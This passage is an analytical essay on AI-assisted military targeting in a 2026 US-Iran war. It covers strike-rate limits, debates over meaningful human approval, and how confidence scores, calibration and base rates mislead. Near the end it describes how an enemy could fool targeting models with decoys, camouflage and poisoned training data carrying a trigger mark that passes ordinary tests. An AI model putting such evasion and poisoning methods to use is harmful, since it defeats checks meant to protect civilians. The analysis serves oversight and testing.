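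CSIS does not count prepared and newly found targets separately, but it suggests that the original list had run out by about the tenth day and that staff needed time to develop new targets. If the list had run out, almost all of the 300 to 500 targets a day after that point must have been new. That would be two to three times the 150 a day that the Israeli targets centre reportedly produced in 2023, and would mean that American staff had eased much of the limit on target selection.

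The list may not have been empty, though. Axios reported that in July the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that forces could return to the 20 per cent of designated targets they had not struck during Epic Fury. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 per cent, roughly 3,000 remained, enough for six to ten more days at the March pace. The ceasefire may have come before forces could reach them. Some may have been too deep for the available bombs, or too sensitive for politicians to approve.

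During the campaign, Just Security noted that the target list increasingly included "dual-use" sites, which serve both military and civilian purposes. A staff that runs short of missile sites can keep up its daily total by adding bridges and power stations, which are easier to find. A steady 400 a day could therefore reflect faster analysis, a wider definition of what to attack, or both.

The fighting resumed in July with two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow shipping route off Iran's southern coast. Cooper reported that forces had mostly exhausted the designated targets, and he advised stopping unless Trump wanted to return to major combat operations. As Axios reports it, he argued that the strikes had already greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that there was no point in continuing them, not that analysts were too slow. Weapons can be left without targets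 because staff cannot find the remaining launchers or because few are left that are worth striking, and more software helps only with the first problem.

### More targets struck and no decisive result

Removing the limit on the number of strikes may not be enough to win a war. Steven Feldstein, a former American deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that forces use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as they can. The systems do not assess whether striking faster brings victory. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the Iran war did not support that view.

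According to O'Connor, the war had produced no decisive result by 26 November, almost nine months after it began. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had replaced him. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the strait.

The campaign's defenders judge it by narrower aims. Cooper told senators that Epic Fury had met all its objectives to "significantly degrade" Iran's military and that his forces had destroyed more than 90 per cent of Iran's 8,000 naval mines, according to CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened*. Heinrichs calculates in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, a Hudson Institute analysis, that Iran's launches fell by about 90 per cent within 100 hours and stayed low.

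These are considerable military results, and if the only aim were to weaken Iran's forces, they could reasonably count as success. They also help explain why the strait stayed dangerous, because destroying just over 90 per cent of 8,000 mines leaves up to 800. Even a small number of remaining mines or missiles may be enough to persuade a shipowner to keep a tanker in port.

The timing of the drop in Iranian launches suggests that later strikes brought diminishing returns. Most of the drop came in the first four days. By then, American forces had hit just over 2,000 targets, according to figures that Airwars collected, or about a sixth of the one-month total. Strikes on the other 10,000 targets may still have kept launches low or destroyed factories whose loss would matter later. CSIS also warns that Iran may have been holding back its remaining missiles, in which case the bombing caused less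 of the drop than the chart suggests.

Iran could also rebuild. By the end of August, Trump and his aides were considering limited strikes to stop it from restoring the radar and missiles it used against ships, according to Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026). A radar that the enemy replaces within months can count twice in the total of targets struck, although the second strike leaves the enemy no worse off than the first did. The total also includes mistakes, such as the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

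Iran endured more than five weeks of daily strikes and went on fighting, which counts against Sariel's theory that a steady flow of new targets ends a war. He could fairly reply that the ceasefire interrupted the flow while thousands of designated targets had yet to be struck. That reply would be more convincing if there were some sign that Iran had been close to giving way, but after three weeks of bombing, CSIS saw few indications that Iranian officials wanted a ceasefire.

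The problem also arises without AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time with help from AI. O'Connor likens Cooper's exhausted target list to earlier remarks by Curtis LeMay, an Air Force general during the Korean War, and Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary when the war in Afghanistan began. Software that finds targets faster may help a force exhaust its list sooner, but the political problem will remain.

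### Telling the limits apart

Defenders of the target-selection claim can accept most of this evidence and reply that the limit depends on the phase and type of war. In a long artillery war, shells may run out first. In the first days of an air campaign against a country with working air defences, a force has a full target bank but too few long-range missiles. Once its aircraft can fly freely with cheap bombs, the supply of new targets matters much more. In a coalition, the slowest step may be any decision on which two countries have to agree. The table of the Iran war fits this reply quite well. But the reply narrows the original claim, because target selection then limits only some campaigns, and only some of the time.

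Whether targets or weapons are waiting shows where the limit lies in a given campaign. If approved targets are waiting for aircraft or weapons, more analysts will not increase the number of strikes. More bombs will not increase it either if armed aircraft and loaded launchers are already waiting for approved targets.

A count of the targets still waiting at the end of each day misses mobile targets that have already left. Suppose sensors detect 500 missile launchers in a week. Of these, 300 drive away while staff are still reviewing them, another 50 leave after approval while an aircraft is on its way, and the force strikes the remaining 150. No targets are waiting at the end of the week, yet the force lost six times as many launchers to slow selection as to slow delivery. An investigator would need to know when each target was detected, approved and struck, and at which stage the force lost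 the ones that got away.

The records would also have to show which weapons can destroy each target. Twenty bunkers may be waiting for heavy penetrating bombs while fighters with small bombs circle in search of trucks, so suitable bombs and targets can both be short on the same afternoon. Prepared and newly found targets need separate counts, as the first day in Iran shows. So do targets that a commander has decided not to strike for political reasons, since more analysts or bombs would not change that decision.

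People also adjust to shortages in ways that hide them. Staff who know there are no missiles left may stop preparing targets for missiles, so the list of approved targets looks short even though the shortage is of weapons. Commanders who are short of targets may relax their standard of evidence, so aircraft no longer wait for targets. A force could get around this with a trial in which it doubled its reviewers for a week and kept its standards and aircraft the same. If it struck no more correct targets than before, review was not the limit that week.

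The United States could probably do much of this analysis with data it already has, because its forces, according to RUSI, use Maven to host and manage their targeting work. CENTCOM's monthly figures give the number of targets struck and flights flown, which cannot show whether targets were waiting for aircraft or aircraft were waiting for targets.

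## Three views of human approval when machines nominate the targets

Most ways of speeding up target selection shorten each review or put more nominations through it. Saving time on searching and file handling does no harm, but a shorter review may also leave less time to think. An analyst with two hours for the file on a farm shed might spend ten minutes wondering why there are children's bicycles outside. A faster process that removes those ten minutes also removes a check that was never part of the written procedure.

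Critics of systems that nominate targets think human approval is turning into a formality. Defenders reply that a trained person judges better with a machine's help than without it. A third group accepts that current reviews cannot keep up, and wants armed forces to redesign them rather than slow the machines down.

### Approval as a formality

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses included Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Amanda Klasing, head of government relations at Amnesty International USA. In their view, the person who approves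 a target controls the decision only if they have time to examine the nomination, information that could cast doubt on it and real freedom to refuse.

When target approval was slower, the delay protected civilians partly by accident. While a file waited for a lawyer or a signature, a newer image could arrive, or a colleague who knew the district might recognise the building. Software that removes the wait also removes these chances to catch a mistake, so militaries can lose a safeguard without anyone deciding to abolish it.

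Delay is an unreliable safeguard, though, because information also becomes outdated while a file waits. A picture taken two hours ago doesn't show the family that arrived an hour ago. The critics' case is stronger when the faster process leaves no time to look for new evidence, which depends on how many nominations arrive. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, doubts that people can fully verify targets as fast as machines now identify them.

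More time helps only if the reviewer can see something that might change their mind. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left and whose screen is full of structures, with a single building highlighted by an AI system. The commander can reject that building but is unlikely to consider the others. A similar problem arises when a program rates a schoolteacher as a likely fighter and shows the analyst the phone contacts that raised his rating. An analyst who checks only those contacts will usually agree with the rating, because the evidence that he is a schoolteacher is somewhere else.

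Freedom to refuse is the hardest of these conditions to check from outside. An officer may have full authority to reject a nomination and still expect trouble for doing so, especially if the building is later found to have held a launcher. Hehir describes targeting interfaces that resemble video games. Some of these interfaces set high quotas for hits and reward successful battalions with more weapons. Responsibility can also be divided so widely that nobody feels a need to object. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders accept an automated output as correct and move on because they assume the machine has already checked it.

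Most of the legal debate has concerned weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as Hehir notes. Such a prohibition would not cover a system like Lavender, because a person formally approves each strike. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that this formal approval has made decision-support systems look more benign than they are. They examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and conclude that the software helps identify, select and nominate targets. In their view, this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

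Their argument bears on the duty to verify in Article 57, which falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack. If a program has gathered and weighed the evidence, and an officer has only confirmed that the result looks plausible, it is not obvious that anyone has done "everything feasible" to verify the target.

Judgment about civilian harm can weaken in the same way. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, a 2026 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires and could make civilian harm seem normal. If a program estimates twelve civilian deaths and the commander's limit is fifteen, an officer in a hurry may approve the strike without asking whether the target justifies twelve deaths.

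These worries lead some organisations to ask for more than better training. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. One condition for ending the moratorium is that states keep the speed and scale of these systems within human cognitive capacities. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asks companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike.

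The critics explain well how approval could become empty, but they have much less evidence of how often it does. Dorsey and Bo work from reported practice. Measuring the effect would require comparing reviewers' quick approvals with the decisions they would have made given more time. Armed forces do not publish such comparisons and may not keep the records. According to Hehir, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used when it was pressed about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024.

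### Better judgment with a machine's help

Critics tend to compare a hurried officer at a screen with a careful one who has plenty of time. Defenders of the new systems compare the hurried officer with the people who chose targets before, who were also tired and rushed and had less information.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output and relied on their own mistaken judgment. On this account, everyone on the plane would have survived if the ship's crew had trusted the machine more.

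The Vincennes case is good evidence that rejecting correct advice can kill, but weaker evidence for the defenders' view that people judge well when machines speed them up. The crew had a person in control, a formal chain of command and accurate information aboard the ship, and they still made a terrible decision under the kind of time pressure that the critics fear.

Kahn and colleagues also offer an explanation for why such cases get less attention. Psychological research has found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If an officer follows a bad recommendation and a strike kills a family, investigators have an obvious decision to examine. If the officer ignores a correct warning that the family is there, the family still dies, but the machine may not come up in the inquiry.

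Machine help can also widen what a reviewer sees. According to a Palantir demonstration covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, a good deal of relevant information about civilians sits in free text, pictures and other unstructured data, and the volume of data and the pace of targeting make it extremely difficult to work through by hand. On this argument, a reviewer without software judges with less information, and never learns, for example, about the message in which a neighbour mentions that six families are sheltering in the basement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting, still grants a serious case for AI in military systems because it can process information at a scale and speed that no human team can match.

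The defenders' other main claim is that forces can train people to use the advice well. Kahn and colleagues regard over-reliance as mainly a matter of human factors and training, and found less of it among West Point cadets than among comparable members of the public. They caution that this result has limits, and that officers might be more prone to over-trust than civilians because they are under pressure to decide quickly and have a limited technical understanding of AI. They also cite earlier research in which people over-relied more often on software that was consistently accurate than on software whose accuracy varied, so better machines could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

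Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a Senate committee the American government's simpler version of this position: "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. In Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, rejects the idea that forces approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. He says analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and commanders make the final decision.

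Hegseth's statement is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the software attacks on its own authority, but not to Dorsey and Bo, who accept that a person approves the strike and ask how much the approval involves. Fecteau is also concerned about this. He thinks AI recommendations can create an "aura of probabilistic certainty" that leads operators increasingly to confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it.

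Refusals would be better evidence, since a reviewer who never refuses may not be examining the targets. In Ynetnews' *IDF*, unnamed Israeli defence officials said during a 2025 offensive in Gaza that hundreds of potential targets had failed the approval stages and that every officer in the process could halt a strike or object to it. If they are right, approval was more than a formality, at least for those targets.

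The claim is hard to weigh without the total number of nominations. Three hundred refusals out of 1,000 would suggest a demanding review, but 300 out of 30,000 would be 1 percent. The officials did not say whether machines had nominated any of these targets. They said reviewers rejected the targets because the expected harm was disproportionate or because hostages might be present. Neither reason requires doubting the file's description of the target, so a review could be strict about who is near a building and still accept nearly everything in the file about the building itself.

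### Redesigning the review

An autumn 2026 article in War on the Rocks agrees with the critics about the danger and with the defenders about the technology. It argues that Western forces cannot keep their present model of human oversight while using AI at machine speed, so they should redesign oversight rather than abandon it. It also calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgments stay with humans, before they fully integrate the systems.

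The case for urgency rests partly on a figure of about 86 seconds per targeting decision, which comes from dividing 24 hours by a thousand strikes, the widely cited pace of the Iran war. This assumes that one person made every decision in turn. The forty reviewers in the earlier invented example, working ten hours each, would have 24 minutes per target. Many of the targets on the first day in Iran also came from files that staff had prepared long before. The figure is a good reason to redesign the job of a single commander who insists on approving every strike, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

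The article's more useful contribution is a distinction drawn from British practice, in which a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser answers whether it should. The article gives the example of a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths who is staying in a crowded district. Staff have positively identified him, and the expected civilian harm is within the legal limits. But the compound is near a site of great cultural importance, and he is in contact with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. When he prepares to leave, the force must choose between a strike that would probably end the talks and a delay that would probably mean losing him. The article argues that no algorithm can resolve this and that a person has to weigh the two options and answer for the result.

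Machines would do more of the remaining work, including part of the checking. The article proposes a "live red team", a program that continuously tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. If the targeting software nominates the covered truck beside the shed, the red team might look for evidence against striking it, such as a food company's delivery schedule or a recent photograph of a nearby market. It could do this for every nomination, which no human staff could manage. The article also says people must be able to audit how a system reached its recommendation, because investigators can learn from a mistaken strike only if they can reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

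This is an attractive idea, but a second program that draws on the same database will repeat the database's errors. If a clinic is listed as a barracks, the nominating program and the red team may both accept the listing, and the officer will see two systems agree and feel more confident. A bill that three members of the U.S. House introduced in July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

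The critics would also object to the starting point of the compound example. In the example, staff have already identified the man and estimated the civilian harm correctly, so the officer only has to decide what to do with reliable information. Dorsey and Bo worry about how the officer gets that information. Reserving the final political judgment for a person would not help much if the man had been misidentified.

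### Responsibility, and what it requires

None of these positions makes software responsible for a strike. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Lushenko, who has surveyed military attitudes to AI, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that soldiers and the public both think people should oversee these systems.

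The Pentagon and its critics disagree about whether formal responsibility is enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". In the Pentagon's view, naming a responsible commander keeps the decision human. The War on the Rocks article adds that commanders have a strong incentive to want good checks, since a mistake can end their careers and perhaps put them in prison. The critics would answer that this incentive is of little use to a commander who can't check the target, and that a commander with 90 seconds and one screen may simply be the person who takes the blame.

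Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that someone investigating a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, if staff had used an AI system, on its output. That test is sensible, and all three camps could probably accept it, but they would need to agree about some facts to apply it.

### Four questions of fact

Part of the dispute is about how many mistakes are acceptable, which no experiment can settle. The rest depends largely on facts about the machines and the people who use them.

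If the confidence scores are well calibrated for the district and month in which the force is fighting, a commander can reasonably spend less time on high-scoring targets and send the doubtful cases to the best analysts. The defenders' argument depends on something like this being true, as does any argument for letting machines take over part of the review. Unreliable scores are most dangerous on the busiest days, when the officer has little other information to judge by.

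It is unclear whether reviewers have enough time, partly because sources disagree about how long they spend on each target. Hehir writes that operators in Gaza spent seconds on each approval. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports of such short checks with Lavender were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. A large number of nominations does not by itself show that reviews are rushed. *Human vs Machine*, published by The Cipher Brief, reports that Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take 2,000 hours, or fifty people working forty-hour weeks, and an army at war could find that many people. Ten minutes may be enough to identify a tank but too short to review a man's telephone records.

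It is also uncertain whether trained officers defer too readily to machines, as the critics expect. An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*. If that holds in real operations, training that only teaches officers to be suspicious of software could make their decisions worse.

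Finally, over-trust may or may not have caused the errors in real strikes. After the strike on the school in Minab, officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon has not released the full investigation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Fecteau thinks flawed intelligence was the more likely cause. These explanations can all be true, since a database can be out of date while the person reading it assumes that the software would have caught the problem. An analyst with an old paper file in 2003 might have made the same mistake, so to establish over-trust, an investigator would have to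 show that someone could have found the error and failed to look because of the machine.

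## What a machine's confidence score measures and when it misleads

A commander who lets reviewers spend less time on high-scoring targets is relying on the scores to match how often the model is right. The way a model computes a score doesn't guarantee that match, so someone has to test the scores on the same kinds of target and in the same kind of place as in actual use.

### How a picture of a truck becomes 0.87

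A program that labels images usually chooses from a fixed list. Take the covered truck from the earlier example and a model with three labels: rocket truck, ordinary truck and water tanker. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, turns the image into one raw number per label, say 4, 2 and 0. A standard formula, the softmax, then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total:

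score for "rocket truck" = e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 63.0 = 0.87

The other two labels get 0.12 and 0.02. The formula turns any three numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so the scores would look like probabilities whatever the original numbers were.

Now the camera films a mobile crane, which is not on the list. The crane resembles nothing the network has learned, and the raw numbers come out as 1, −1 and −3. Each is three lower than before, but the gaps between them have not changed, so the formula again gives 0.87 for "rocket truck". The score compares the labels with one another and does not measure how well any of them fits the image.

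The score also depends on the size of the gaps between the raw numbers. If the raw numbers were 8, 4 and 0, the score would be 0.98. A model whose raw numbers were all twice as large would put the labels in the same order and make the same mistakes, but with higher scores. Training tends to widen the gaps. Engineers adjust the network to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label, which is 0.14 at a score of 0.87 and 0.02 at 0.98. A large network that already labels every training picture correctly can therefore still reduce its penalty by raising its scores. It then gives similarly high scores to new pictures, including some it labels incorrectly.

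Engineers can partly undo this after training with temperature scaling. They take labelled pictures that the network has not seen and choose one number to divide all the raw numbers by, so that the scores fit the results as closely as possible. Dividing raw numbers of 4, 2 and 0 by two, for example, lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.67. The method takes little computation and does not change which label the network picks, but engineers can rely on it only for pictures like the ones they used.

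Models that rate people often work differently. Airwars describes risk profiling with decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's calls, contacts and movements. A random forest combines many such trees, and its score can be the share of them that end at "member". If 70 trees out of 100 do, the score is 0.7. But all 100 trees were trained on the same records, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 70 separate witnesses. A rating of seven out of ten, like that of the fictional Christo, means a 70 per cent chance of membership only if someone has checked that seven in ten people with that rating are members.

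### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, engineers run the model on cases whose true answers they know. They group the outputs by score and count how many in each group are right. *Expected calibration error* turns the comparison into one number:

expected calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (cases in the group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average score|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. Suppose a model scores 100 cases at 0.9 and gets 70 right, and scores another 100 at 0.6 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05. Each group holds half the cases, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The scores differ from the model's actual accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average, but an officer who acts only on the high scores is relying on scores that are 20 points too high.

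Even with an overall calibration error of zero, a model's scores can be dangerously high in some settings. For example, a model might give a score of 0.9 to 100 trucks, 80 in open desert and 20 in a town, and be right about 78 of the desert trucks and 12 of those in town. It is right about 90 of the 100, as the score implies, but only 60 per cent of the time in the town, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. Testers would find this if they calculated the error separately for towns and had enough town cases to do it.

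Besides being well calibrated, a useful model has to give true targets higher scores than everything else. If 2 per cent of the vehicles in a region are rocket trucks, a program that gives every vehicle a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to tell a rocket truck from a bus.

Very high scores are hard to check because errors should be rare. A model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases (0.99 to the power of 300). A tester therefore needs about 300 verified cases with no errors to be reasonably sure that a model is right at least 99 per cent of the time when it gives a score of 0.99, and would need another 300 for a different district or sensor.

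A force at war may not have 300 verified cases. Routine assessment after a strike may not establish whether the target was correctly identified, so a force can strike hundreds of targets without adding a verified case. Most of the cases that are checked later are nominations that someone approved. They can show how often high scores were wrong, but little about the true targets that scored too low for anyone to see.

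### The same software in three districts

Suppose software examines 100,000 people in a district, of whom 2,000 are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. That makes 1,800 fighters and 4,900 of the other 98,000 people. Precision is therefore 1,800 ÷ 6,700, or 27 per cent, so almost three in four of the people flagged are not fighters.

| Fighters among 100,000 people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
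|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The software is the same in every row, and only the base rate changes. A fighter is 18 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else (90 ÷ 5), so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 18. With 2,000 fighters, the odds are 2 to 98 before the flag and 36 to 98 after it, which again gives a 27 per cent chance that a flagged person is a fighter. Airwars says that risk-profiling models often classify civilians as combatants, and even a fairly good model can do this when fighters are rare.

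Scores can therefore lose their calibration when a force moves the software to another district. If engineers calibrate it in the district with 10,000 fighters, a flag gets a score of about 0.67. In the district with 2,000 fighters, the same phone records still produce 0.67, although the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is now 27 per cent. Calibration can also fail when the software stays in place and nobody changes it. If fighters die, flee or hide until only 500 remain, precision drops to about 8 per cent.

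Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but in war nobody knows it exactly. The base rate also depends on who counts as a fighter. If a headquarters decides to include couriers and police officers, it counts some previously false nominations as correct, and the reported precision rises.

A force can raise precision by narrowing the search first. If analysts examine only 5,000 people whom sensors have placed near launch sites, and 1,000 of them are fighters, software with the same rates flags 900 fighters and 200 civilians, so precision is 82 per cent. This is a fair reply to critics who apply the 27 per cent figure to every system. But it depends on the software still wrongly flagging only 5 per cent of civilians, and those who live beside a launch site probably look more like fighters in the data than other civilians do. If the software flags 20 per cent of them,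 precision is only 53 per cent.

### What a lower threshold adds to the list

In the table below, the software again examines 100,000 people, 2,000 of them fighters. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 490 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,960 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 27% |
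| 0.5 | 1,940 | 60 | 14,700 | 12% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the people added are less likely to be fighters than the precision of the whole list suggests. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 500 fighters and 1,470 other people, or about three others for each fighter. That ratio rises to about ten between 0.8 and 0.7, and to 70 between 0.7 and 0.5. The scores in this example are also badly calibrated, because only 9 per cent of the people who score between 0.7 and 0.8 are fighters.

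If the scores were well calibrated, a commander could work out where to set the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake:

threshold = cost of a false nomination ÷ (cost of a false nomination + cost of a missed target)

If a false nomination is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold should be 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5. This puts Schmitt and Schauss's objection to a single standard of certainty in mathematical form, since the harm from a mistake differs between a lone launcher in the desert and a flat in a crowded block. The harm also depends on what happens next. A false nomination that a careful reviewer will probably catch wastes some staff time, so a low threshold can make sense for deciding what to show an analyst, but much less sense for deciding what to treat as identified.

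No formula can determine how serious each kind of error is. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept, which is a claim about the commanders' choice and not about the quality of the software.

If precision stays the same, processing more targets produces more errors. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Assuming, for illustration, that 90 per cent of the targets were correct in both cases, the number of wrong ones would rise from about 100 to 500 a day.

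### "90 per cent accurate"

The system that flags 1,800 fighters and 4,900 other people has at least three figures that a seller could call its accuracy. It finds 90 per cent of the fighters. It classifies 94.9 per cent of all 100,000 people correctly, mostly because 93,100 of them are civilians it does not flag. Of the people it flags, 27 per cent are fighters. A program that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent of people correctly but find no fighters. A claim of 90 per cent accuracy is therefore unclear unless the person making it explains what they counted and among which cases.

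The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Livingstone (2026) repeats the data in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, an article for Military Times. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts did so 84 per cent of the time. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

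A 60 per cent rate of correct identification could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tanks. Someone has to search the rest of the image if Maven misses tanks, and check the boxes it draws if it labels tractors as tanks. The overall figure also depends on the mix of weather in the test. If a quarter of the images were taken in bad conditions and Maven scored 30 per cent on them, it must have scored 70 per cent on the others to reach 60 overall.

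Maven could still help the analysts even though its figure is lower than theirs. Suppose the percentages refer to tanks found, so analysts miss 16 in 100 and Maven misses 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same tank only about 6 times in 100 (0.16 × 0.40), so together they find more tanks than either would alone. If both miss the same well-hidden tanks, the pair may still miss 16. The data is at least two years old, and the military has changed Maven a good deal since then, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to the system that American forces used against Iran.

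### Conditions unlike the training data

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Engineers had trained it to find a single missile in sensor data taken from an oblique angle. *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, published by HotHardware, reports that the testers then used it to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right only about 25 per cent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 per cent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

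Simpson said that the low accuracy was neither surprising nor his greatest concern. A program that fails at a new angle does little harm if it also gives low scores, because analysts know to look for themselves, but this one kept giving high scores. If its average score was 90 per cent, its expected calibration error was at least 0.65 however the testers grouped the cases, because the average gap between score and accuracy across the groups cannot be smaller than the overall gap of 0.90 − 0.25.

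This was one experimental program, and engineers today can train on far more data. The account is still useful as history because it shows the same failure as the crane example. More data fixes that failure only if it includes the new conditions. Temperature scaling on the oblique images would not have helped either, since the scores may already have been accurate for those images.

Maven's first models had a related problem. Bharat Patel, who worked on the project, says in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part* that the team received a lot of data that did not contain the relevant targets, and that the models performed poorly once they went into operation. The team learned that it had to keep collecting relevant data. A later Army project on recognising tanks with an infrared sensor had no data at all, so the engineers had to build a recording box and put it next to the sensor.

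The choice of test pictures can hide the weakness. If testers pick pictures at random from the same drone flights that supplied the training data, the model may be tested on the video frame right after one it trained on, and its scores will look well calibrated. A harder test uses whole places, seasons or viewing angles that were left out of the training data. Companies have an interest in which test a military chooses. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over policy on the testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake.

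### An enemy who wants a high score

Calibration depends on future cases resembling the tested ones, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. If a region has 100 real launchers and a model flags 90 of them along with 10 harmless vehicles, its precision is 90 per cent. If the enemy then sets out 200 inflatable launchers and the model flags 160 of them, precision falls to 35 per cent (90 of 260 flags). The decoys may also score higher than the real launchers, which are under nets.

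Camouflage causes the opposite error, a missed target. If the threshold for review is 0.8, an analyst never sees a launcher that scores 0.3 under its net, and nobody records the mistake. Lowering the threshold to catch such launchers will also send analysts more false detections, such as tractors.

ChinaTalk lists poisoned data among an adversary's tools, alongside camouflage, deception and electronic warfare. An enemy who can tamper with the training pictures might label every truck that has a certain painted mark as a civilian vehicle. The model would then miss marked trucks in the field, but it would pass an ordinary test because the test pictures contain no such mark. Its calibration results would probably look normal too.

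Forged data can mislead a targeting system even if the forger has no access to the model. A forged message about rockets in a basement, for instance, could raise the confidence score for a real block of flats. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that AI helps people produce synthetic images, forged documents and disinformation in bulk, while militaries are tempted to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public data because their systems work better with more data. The article warns that people who corrupt the data may intend only to fool a targeting system but end up causing civilian harm or escalation.

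### Old records and wrong labels

A model can process its inputs perfectly and still give a wrong answer because the inputs are wrong. According to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, expects engineers to eventually eliminate invented answers and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), but he thinks bad source data will always be a problem.

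Confidence scores often mislead because the files behind them are out of date. If one site in 50 changes its use each year and nobody updates the files, about 18 per cent of files that were correct at the start will be wrong after ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A confidence score of 0.95 stored in such a file will stay at 0.95 unless someone recalculates it from new evidence.

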